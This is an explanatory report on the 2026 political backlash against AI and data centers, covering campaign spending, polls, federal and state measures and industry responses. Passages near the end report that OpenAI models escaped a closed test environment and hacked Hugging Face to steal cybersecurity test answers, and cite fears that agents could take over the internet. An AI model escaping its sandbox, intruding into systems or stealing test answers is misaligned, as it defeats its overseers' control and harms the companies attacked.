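| Colorado 8th District | None listed | About $1.6 million | Won |

Most of the money that the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent on the losing side went to the Ohio Senate race. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million there to help Jon Husted, the Republican, but Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, won. In other races, the two industries spent only about $11 million on the losing side, less than they spent on the winning side. Brown had made data centers a central issue and called Husted "the face of data centers", but nearly all the super PAC money in White's account of the race came from the cryptocurrency industry, which opposed Brown for other reasons.

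AI groups alone spent about $7.6 million on losing candidates and $2.5 million on winners in these 12 races, so about three-quarters of their money went to losers. Some of the money spent on losers went to primaries that those candidates won before losing in November. The total for winners includes nearly $1 million from a super PAC that focused mainly on AI regulation, though its donor made a fortune in cryptocurrency.

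Some of the AI money spent on losing campaigns came from supporters of regulation. Public First backed the Republican who lost in Alabama, but it was on the winning side in Colorado, where it opposed Representative Gabe Evans, who lost his seat. According to Stan, Public First called the midterms "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The statement fairly described its rival's record but left out Public First's own defeats, including that of Bores, on whom it had spent $15 million.

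### How a network can lose and still claim a high win rate

A Fairshake spokesman told a cryptocurrency newsletter that candidates backed by Fairshake had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

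White's numbers add up to 84 wins in 92 races, almost the same as Fairshake's. The two sides agree on the results but disagree about whether winning a safe seat is an achievement. Even if Fairshake had lost all 18 competitive races, its 74 easy wins would have given it a success rate of 80%. It could raise that rate by spending small amounts in more safe districts.

Fairshake's record looks worse when measured by dollars spent, because this measure gives more weight to the races the group cared about most. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

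The same method would overstate the AI networks' influence. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money in safe seats, so many of the candidates it supported won. They will sit in Congress and may be grateful, so the money was not necessarily wasted. But a high win rate is no evidence that the spending changed any results, or that voters had become more favorable to AI.

Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million, a fifth of what it started with but still enough to dominate several primaries.

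### Whether data centers decided races

Journalists and politicians quickly credited voter opposition to data centers for Democratic victories. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that this opposition "helped shape key races". Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt one of the top issues of the election.

The best national evidence for this view is an NBC News exit poll, reported by Stanciuc, in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community and 56% considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The 76% nearly matches the 77% who voted against data centers in the local measures, which suggests that the towns with measures were less unusual than their petitions would imply.

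The exit poll's 56% is harder to interpret because a voter who rates one issue at a time can call AI, prices, healthcare and the war with Iran all major factors. In The Argument's poll, which let voters choose only two issues, 6% named AI. The 56% also includes people who voted for candidates friendly to AI and people who would have supported the same party anyway, and neither group's concern about data centers changed a result.

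An issue can decide a close race even if few voters put it first. Suppose 6% of voters care about AI more than almost anything else, and a third of them switch from the Republican to the Democrat because of it. Then 2% of all voters have changed sides, which moves the margin by 4 points. That would be enough to decide many close elections, but not enough to explain an easy win.

The national swing toward Democrats is the main reason for doubt. By November 5, Bonatesta reports, Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures and added members in 54 chambers across 33 states, while Republicans had not added members in any chamber. Democrats also won control of Congress. A Democrat who attacked data centers would probably have done better than the party's previous candidate even if voters had ignored the issue. Ruddock, who supports the case against data centers, accepts that statewide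 victories rarely depend on one issue and lists grocery prices, corruption and immigration enforcement among voters' other concerns.

Elections in which the parties didn't compete against each other are better evidence, because the swing to Democrats can't explain their results. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it, and the city banned data centers the same day. In Utah, State Senate President J. Stuart Adams unexpectedly lost a Republican primary after trying to repair his image on data centers, according to Gizmodo. Along with the council vote in Festus, these are the clearest cases in which politicians appear to have lost their jobs over data centers. The evidence is stronger in Piqua than in Utah, because primary voters may have had other complaints about Adams.

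The evidence that data centers affected races between the parties is weaker. They may have helped Democrats most in Georgia's utility commission race, where the office dealt directly with voters' complaint. In the governors' races, they probably added to victories that had larger causes. Detailed returns from Ohio could help show how much they mattered, since many voters there marked a data center measure and a choice for governor on the same ballot. If Democrats gained no more in towns with a measure than in similar towns without one, then people who wanted to stop a data center did so through the measure and chose a governor for other reasons. A larger gain would suggest that the issue had moved votes between the parties, though it could also come from new voters whom organizers brought to the polls.

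## What presidents, Congress and states have done

In 2026, governments responded to the backlash mostly with promises, voluntary agreements and temporary orders. The most important federal law, which President Trump signed on December 3, requires data centers to pay their assigned share of transmission costs. New York had paused large data centers by executive order. Many governors elected in November had promised restrictions but had not yet taken office.

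### Trump's position from March to December

Trump began his second term by revoking Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight. He waited more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Meanwhile, his administration concentrated on data center construction. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the Energy and Defense departments began working with companies to build them on federal sites, and that the Army Corps of Engineers eased permitting under the Clean Water Act.

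On March 4, as technology companies promised to cover their data centers' power costs, Trump said the companies "need some PR help" because people expected data centers to raise electricity prices. "It's not going to happen," he added (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump admits the hyperscalers ‘need some PR help’*). Electricity prices had risen 6.3% in the previous year, only partly because of data centers. But data centers did raise customers' costs in PJM's region, so better publicity would not have removed the complaint.

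In June, Trump signed an order letting the government check the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers could choose whether to take part, Newsday reports. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead.

Trump became more combative over the summer. In early August, he said Texas would be making a mistake if it refused data centers, because they "could be bigger than oil", according to Goldenstein (2026). On August 31, he wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and warned that "if we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame", according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026).

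On September 14, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX". Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had supported him. Amodei cited a July cyberattack in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that regulation would help China.

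Trump also described a "SICK conspiracy" against both AI and data centers, combining two groups with little in common. Amodei and Altman run companies that need enormous data centers, while many residents who oppose data centers have never campaigned about rogue AI.

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and the heads of major AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord. It covers internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight but is not legally binding, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers and said he planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary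 safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's new term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group had adopted its charter by mid-October.

Trump's tone softened further in early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The two statements are compatible if companies set the guardrails themselves, as they do under the accord. Since September, Trump had moved from denying the danger to accepting voluntary precautions, but he still did not support strict rules.

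### The December deadlines

The accord had set no dates. At a meeting on December 3, the task force and the six companies that had signed it (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

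The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore meet every December deadline before any auditing had taken place. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which signed the March pledge on power costs, are not among the six.

The White House had considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. As of early December, a company would not be fined for missing a deadline, though it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

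### Which complaints the White House answered

Trump's power pledge and the December law respond to complaints about electricity bills. The accord, the task force and the June order mostly respond to worries about hacking, national security and loss of control over AI. For example, the accord's controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post.

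Some of the public shares those worries, and most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. But an audit doesn't slow development, and none of these steps protects a worker's job or a teenager who confides in a chatbot. At the September meeting, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, which suggests the companies also hoped the accord would improve their reputation.

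Other federal actions gave residents more to complain about. Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026) reports that in July, the Environmental Protection Agency said power plants not connected to the public grid are exempt from its Acid Rain Program. The agency said this would make it easier to build power plants for data centers, but it could also mean more pollution for people living beside them. One person told Spotlight PA that residents "certainly don't like having the choice taken away from them."

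### The power-line law

Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3. Most of it is about building energy projects faster. It changes permitting requirements in four environmental statutes and expands federal authority over interstate transmission lines, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026).

News reports describe the law's data center provisions differently. Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) says the law ensures that new AI data centers will not increase consumers' electricity bills. 41NBC's *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026) says the data centers must cover added electricity costs. The most precise report, EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026), describes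 a narrower rule under which eligible data centers and cryptocurrency mines must pay all the transmission costs assigned to them, with limits on how far those costs can shift to other customers.

That would protect households from only part of the costs data centers can add to their bills, since they can also raise capacity and wholesale power prices.

Household bills also depend on how regulators define the costs "assigned" to a data center. If they define them narrowly, a data center could pay its whole share and still leave households with a large bill. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, has 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose rules on dividing these costs. It would normally take public comments before making the rules final.

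### Senator Hawley's bills

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has sponsored several AI bills, most of them with Democrats. Four of the bills address the main subjects of the backlash.

| Bill | What it would require | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors, and criminal penalties for companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them toward self-harm | Passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 22–0 in April |
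| GRID Act | Large data centers would have to get their power from outside the public grid | Introduced |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Large companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department | Introduced |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers would have to submit their most advanced models to an Energy Department testing program | Introduced |

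In June, Hawley (2026) complained in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* that pressure from technology companies was keeping the GUARD Act from a vote in the full Senate. Members of both parties had publicly supported the bill in a 22–0 committee vote, but that vote doesn't show how many senators would give it scarce floor time.

The GRID Act would go further than the December law. A data center with its own power plant doesn't compete with households for electricity from the grid, so it should have much less effect on their bills. But the plant could expose people nearby to pollution, and the gas turbines in Southaven are the obvious example. The EPA's July guidance would exempt similar plants from one set of pollution rules if they stayed off the grid. A data center that leaves the grid also stops helping to pay for it, and DTE expected that help to be the main benefit of the project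 in Saline Township.

The jobs bill would at least put companies' claims about AI and layoffs in a consistent form. The reports would still depend on employers' own explanations and would not count beginners whom companies never hired.

Hawley's risk evaluation bill is the closest to White House policy. The June order invites developers to let the government examine their models, while the bill would require testing before release. It addresses fears of catastrophe more than complaints about utility bills or schools. Opponents can argue that mandatory testing would delay American models while Chinese developers kept releasing theirs.

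In the same essay, Hawley called for "binding legal requirements, not hollow promises" on data centers. The March pledge lacked such requirements, though Hawley did not mention the pledge or the president.

### Senator Sanders and the proposed national moratorium

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, protect workers, and prevent harm to electricity customers and the environment. It had not become law by December.

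A national moratorium would prevent a developer who loses a site in one town from moving to the next. Heatmap Pro's poll in May found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported a national halt. But the moratorium could last far longer than voters expect, because it would end only when Congress agreed on several laws that are hard to pass. Lawmakers who wanted a permanent ban could get one by blocking those laws.

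Trump opposes any slowdown on the grounds that it would benefit China. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, objects that communities could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). A national ban would also block data centers in places that want them, such as Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters had just approved the financing for one. Residents who resent Washington for forcing data centers on them might not want it to ban them everywhere either.

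Sanders has also proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. The tax would be hard to collect fairly because an outsider can rarely tell whether software replaced a particular worker.

Other Democrats want federal regulation but not a national moratorium. Ruddock reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming senator from Michigan, supports federal regulation of the industry and a local moratorium in Ypsilanti Township.

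### Why both parties disagree among themselves

Republican leaders have reasons to support data centers. Trump sees AI as a source of foreign investment and military strength, and nearly every Republican in Congress voted for his 2025 tax law, which includes generous credits for building data centers. But in the Annenberg survey, 54% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. Many of the disputed sites are on farmland, where a data center may compete with farmers for water and power.

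In *Why is Trump defending data centers?*, an August article in The Week, Mathis wrote that Republican candidates had begun to follow public opinion instead of the president. The article suggested that Trump had not adjusted because he was holding fewer rallies, where voters might have told him how unpopular data centers were.

Democrats were more united against the president than on policy. Data center construction employs electricians, plumbers and other building workers, whose unions are important allies of the industry, as Axios notes. Governors want the tax revenue, while environmental groups want limits on water use and gas plants. The fight over the December law "deeply divided Democrats", according to *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026). Faster permits help both renewable energy and fossil fuels, so a Democrat concerned about the climate could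 reasonably vote either way.

The Wisconsin governor's race shows how little party loyalty predicted politicians' positions on AI. David Crowley, the Democrat, opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line, then supported one and won the election.

### Maine's veto and New York's pause

By July 2026, lawmakers in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Maine came closest to passing the first statewide moratorium. In April, its legislature approved a bill to pause data centers of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it.

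Mills said she would have signed the moratorium if it had exempted a data center planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay, where local people supported the project. The legislature failed to override her veto. Any statewide ban faces this difficulty, because a town that has lost its main employer may see a data center very differently from a town surrounded by working farms. Mills's elected successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, so a similar bill would have a better chance in 2027.

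New York's legislature acted next, approving a package of data center rules on June 4 that included a one-year moratorium, according to *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it at once. On July 14, she issued an executive order pausing new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts while state officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the pause lasts up to a year.

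The order was the first statewide moratorium in the country. Large power users in New York, including data centers, were then seeking grid connections for more than 12 gigawatts, so the order could affect a lot of construction. But it was temporary, and a governor can usually withdraw an executive order without a legislative vote.

In early December, a bill with stricter permanent rules had not yet reached Hochul. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that lawmakers, environmental advocates and many upstate residents were urging her to sign it. The bill would matter most after the pause ends, when developers would otherwise return to much the same rules as before.

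### Texas and the cost of tax exemptions

On May 18, the day before the Journal report, Texas Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller, a Republican, called for a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. He was worried about costs to farmers and strain on the power grid, according to the full Journal text in To Vima. He can't stop a data center himself, so the statement was important mainly because of who made it. Miller's elected successor, Democrat Clayton Tucker, says ranchers across the state told him they feared losing scarce water.

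Governor Greg Abbott had more power but moved more slowly. In the summer he called for a "pause", which one critic dismissed because it "could be for one day", Goldenstein reports. He also told regulators to charge data centers for all the power equipment built to serve them, according to Axios. His September order to halt permits was stronger, but his successor, Gina Hinojosa, will decide whether to keep it. She wants a moratorium until the Texas Legislature acts, and its next regular session begins in January 2027.

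Texas also has to decide whether to keep exempting data centers from sales tax. The exemption covers purchases such as servers and cooling equipment, which companies replace every few years. The research group Good Jobs First puts the exemption's projected cost at close to $3.3 billion, Ruddock reports. At the state's 6.25% sales tax rate, that equals the tax on about $53 billion of purchases.

Ending the exemption would raise money, though probably less than $3.3 billion, because some companies would buy less or build in another state. Companies that choose Texas for its land and power would still come. James Talarico, the state's incoming US senator, campaigned against the exemption, but only the state legislature can repeal it. In Wisconsin, Crowley wants to abolish a similar exemption, and New York's package calls for the state to reconsider its tax incentives.

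A tax change is less restrictive than a moratorium. It doesn't stop any projects, so it doesn't help residents who object to noise or water use. But it does address the concerns of people who wonder why the state is giving money to some of the world's richest companies while schools close.

### What changed after the midterms

ABC News reported that Data Center Watch found 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. "Stronger regulation" can mean very little, so the 12 are a better guide to how many states might stop data center construction.

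Even some of the 12 may settle for less. Two days after the election, Crowley said he was discussing requirements for developers to disclose their water and energy use, show that a community supports their project, and keep its energy costs off other people's bills. Those rules would let construction continue. Democrats will control Wisconsin's whole state government, so Crowley will have little excuse if nothing passes.

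Most new governors take office in January, and many legislatures return then too, which helps explain why the first month after the election brought more plans than laws. Bills in Congress expire if they don't pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, and Hawley and Sanders would then have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could still veto what they pass.

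The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted it by July, and a Democratic majority would probably be no more receptive. If it passed, its override of state rules on AI models would not necessarily affect a state's power over land and water.

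### How much was binding by December

The table shows the legal force of the main measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Complaint it addresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| December 3 power-line law | Electricity bills | Binding, but FERC has yet to write the rules |
| New York's pause | Grid, water and pollution | Binding for up to a year |
| Abbott's halt on permits | Water, power and local costs | An order the next governor can reverse |
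| March power pledge | Electricity bills | Voluntary |
| September AI accord | Unsafe or uncontrolled AI | Voluntary |
| GUARD Act | Harm to children | None until Congress passes it |
| Hawley's jobs bill | Layoffs | None until Congress passes it |

Very little of the federal and state response was binding, and the binding measures dealt almost entirely with data centers. Workers had gained no new federal protection from AI, and parents were relying on lawsuits under older consumer protection laws. Cities and counties had passed most of the enforceable restrictions on data center construction.

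ABC News notes that the federal government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models in 2026, which shows that the government can act forcefully against an AI company. It has left most of the public's complaints to voluntary promises, and the difference reflects Trump's priorities more than any lack of power.

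## How the AI industry has answered

While governments relied mostly on voluntary promises, AI executives offered several explanations for the backlash, some companies made promises about water and power, and a few chief executives softened their forecasts about jobs. From July, employees and then chief executives also called for ways to slow AI development, citing safety. No poll shows that any of this had made AI or data centers more popular by early December.

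### What executives thought had gone wrong

Chris Lehane of OpenAI partly blamed "doomers" for the backlash, an explanation that fits 2023 better than 2026. In 2023, when Pew recorded a jump in concern about AI, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development drew wide attention. ChatGPT was also spreading then, so we can't tell from the timing which worried people more.

By 2026, opponents of data centers were far more likely to cite water and energy to Gallup than a dislike of AI. Even voters who expected AI to cause extinction hardly ever called it a top issue.

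Lehane's complaint about negative coverage is harder to judge. Pew found that people who had heard a lot about data centers thought worse of them. But some of the negative coverage was accurate, including reports that data centers had raised capacity costs in PJM's region.

An executive at a Washington conference used the phrase "cave people" to describe people who oppose all development, according to the Journal text in To Vima. The phrase probably plays on CAVE, an old developers' acronym for "citizens against virtually everything". It describes the public poorly, since polls found more support for a local warehouse, or even a nuclear plant, than for a data center.

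Ernest Popescu's "disconnect" fits the polls better. Executives told the Journal that they needed a coordinated effort to publicize the tax revenue from data centers and the ways AI can improve daily life. *Views of AI and data centers*, a Navigator poll (Cousens, Smith and Russell, 2025), found that local growth and tax revenue were among the most appealing benefits, along with well-paid union jobs. But people worried most that data centers would use too much energy and raise their bills, and a campaign about tax revenue doesn't address that worry.

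Bikash Koley, who runs Google's global infrastructure, conceded more than Popescu did. In Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026), Koley said many developers "are not doing it the right way, so people's concerns are legitimate". He also blamed a lack of information, which could mean the secrecy in San Angelo and Pine Island as well as any gap in the public's knowledge.

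### Whether the companies frightened people themselves

Lehane warned that talking about AI "from a fear perspective" would drive fear, but some of the most prominent people who talk about it that way run AI companies. Ford (2026) argued in *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics* that the industry had "gleefully sold its products as harmful to the interests of ordinary people".

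Politicians in both parties made similar complaints in October. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said AI executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell the technology's value (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Dario Amodei of Anthropic about his "panic-inducing commentary". Lawmakers told Curi that executives alternated between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Amodei's September essay moves within a few paragraphs from cures for most major diseases to agents that could take over the internet.

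Deroy Murdock argued in *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash* (2026), a column in the conservative Daily Signal, that the companies say too little in defense of investments he thought worth celebrating. He pointed to Monterey Park, California, where voters banned data centers by 86% to 14% in June. The two criticisms are compatible, since a company can talk a lot about catastrophe while saying little to the town where it wants to build.

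The politicians were giving their impressions, and the polls are only a rough check on them. If the September warnings had done much damage, opposition should have grown faster afterward. In POLITICO's polls, opposition to a data center near home grew by about 2.2 points a month from January to July and by 3 points a month from July to October. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the warnings were not about data centers.

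Warnings about jobs may have done more harm, because they match what graduates and their parents were already hearing from employers. Gizmodo reports that by early June, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against wholesale automation, hiring freezes and layoffs. Altman had also changed his forecast of AI's effect on work. Either man may have revised his view sincerely, or because he saw that the old one was bad for business.

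Not everyone in the industry adopted the softer line. In September, Amodei still listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's main risks. Workers who heard both messages had little reason to prefer the comforting one, especially when other executives were attributing job cuts at their companies to AI.

### Google's water commitments

On June 3, 2026, Google published five commitments on water, the resource that opponents of data centers mention most often in their own words. The table lists the terms from Google's page, last updated in November.

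| Commitment | Terms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replenish more water than its sites consume | By 2030 | Whether the water returns to the places that lost it |
| Help modernize local water systems | More than $500 million committed so far | How much any one town gets |
| Protect watersheds at risk | Air cooling or recycled water where the source is at high risk | Google makes the assessment |
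| Report water use | Every year, by data center location | Residents may need the figure before a project's approval |
| Use alternatives such as treated wastewater | No target | How much fresh water this will save |

Axios noted that none of these commitments was new on its own. The first dates from 2021, according to Google (2026), and originally applied to an average across the company's offices and data centers, so a surplus in one place could offset a shortage in another.

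The $500 million may not be new either. Willson (2026), in *Google vows $500M for local water projects amid data center push*, described it as a pledge meant to offset local backlash, but Google describes it on its page as money committed "to date". For comparison, Murdock cites a forecast that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company would together spend more than $670 billion on capital projects in 2026. If Google's parent accounted for a quarter of that, $500 million would be about 0.3% of its capital spending for the year.

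Google has a plausible route to the 2030 target. In 2024, it consumed 7.2 billion gallons of fresh water and replenished about 4.5 billion. It replenished more than 7 billion in 2025 and expects its existing projects to replenish 19 billion a year by 2030, more than two and a half times its 2024 consumption. Google's executives declined to predict how much water the company will use by then.

The benefit to residents depends on the project. Google's list includes leak detection in Omaha and water reuse at a treatment plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, which can directly help a local supply. It also includes a stream restoration for Apache trout in Arizona and amenities for a park in Arkansas. Those projects may be worthwhile, but they would do little for someone whose well is running low near a data center.

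Air cooling saves water, but it can also worsen another complaint, higher electricity bills. It uses about 10% more energy than evaporative cooling on average and roughly 20% more on a hot day, Koley told Axios. A data center that would draw 500 megawatts with evaporative cooling might therefore need another 100 megawatts on a hot afternoon, when many grids are already near their limit. Capacity costs depend on those peaks, so the extra demand could raise bills across the region. Google argues that this sometimes makes evaporative cooling the better choice, and about two-thirds of its data centers use it.

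Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have also announced water goals over the past several years. On electricity, the main promise was the March power pledge.

### The calls to slow down

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI progress. The "frontier" in the title means the most advanced models. The statement had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

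The statement asked Washington to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but it did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Altman said OpenAI had paused its model training afterward. He later said companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against the new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

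In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each participant gains by refusing to. All the AI companies might prefer a slower race, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the others. So the signers wanted government help to check that rivals, including those in China, were slowing down too.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

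The heads of rival AI companies supported Dario Amodei within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, called the direction correct. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

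The chiefs repeated their appeals on November 30, two months after signing the voluntary White House accord. Amodei now wanted a law with five elements, including risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can be used to build more powerful AI. One proposal was to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass people. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

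### Safety or public opinion

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, both about safety. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, could take over the internet. He mentioned the public briefly, writing that "society must have a say" and that a slower pace would allow time for debate. The July statement also focused on losing control of AI.

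Berkowitz also saw a political motive. Data centers were unpopular, the midterms were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Endorsing restraint might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

The plans favor the safety explanation. A company trying to calm the public would probably have offered something on electricity, water or jobs, but the plans center on models and how companies build them. The calls also followed the July security breach more closely than they followed any change in the polls. If they were a publicity campaign, it went badly, judging by the reaction Curi found in Washington. The chiefs could still have had both motives, and the approaching election may have influenced when they spoke.

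Slower development would not necessarily mean fewer data centers. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Companies also need data centers to run the models they already have.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, twice accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. This happens when an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it, often to give established companies an advantage over new ones. In September, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop".

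In November, Sacks objected that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules but that businesses making small, specialized models could not. He is right about the arithmetic, since a $10 million annual audit would be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but would put one with $5 million out of business. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies, so the objection depends on where Congress sets the threshold for counting as one. A high threshold would spare most startups, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

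Anthropic has partly done what Sacks dared it to do. It has begun working with outside evaluators, and Amodei said the company had delayed some releases and postponed an early stage of training its next model by six weeks. Six weeks is a significant delay for a company in such a fast-moving field, but it hardly amounts to an industry slowdown.

Critics on the left distrusted the same proposals for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The Associated Press reported that the company went public in November. Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors have the threat of government penalties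 behind them. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) likewise wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Karpf's point about penalties was strongest in September, when Amodei was offering a voluntary commitment. By November, Amodei was asking Congress to make the rules mandatory and let the government block training or releases. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would take a large risk by giving officials that power over its own products. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals still had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

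### Whether messages and concessions change minds

Navigator tested two replies to the argument that America should build more data centers to create jobs, grow the economy and compete with China. Under the first, construction would continue with protections for consumers and the environment, and technology companies would pay "their fair share". That reply had a net rating of +44. The second reply, to "slow or stop" construction, had a net rating of +4.

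This suggests that in December 2025 many voters would have settled for conditions. But the two replies differ in several ways, and the second may have put some people off by also saying that data centers hurt people's health and made "tech billionaires even richer". The poll used an opt-in panel of registered voters and took place before most of the growth in opposition, when 32% were still unsure about a local data center.

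Companies then promised much of what the more popular reply asked for, but opposition kept growing. In Heatmap Pro's surveys, it rose 20 points between February and May, even though companies signed the power pledge in March. Google made its water commitments a few days after the May survey, and opposition rose only 4 more points by August. That slowdown is weak evidence that the commitments helped, since opposition was already so high that fewer people were left to join it.

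These comparisons can't show what opinion would have been without the promises, which many voters may never have heard of. Curi took an October poll, in which most Americans called AI bad for society, as a sign that OpenAI's outreach had failed. But one poll taken after a campaign can't show whether the campaign helped a little, did nothing or made matters worse.

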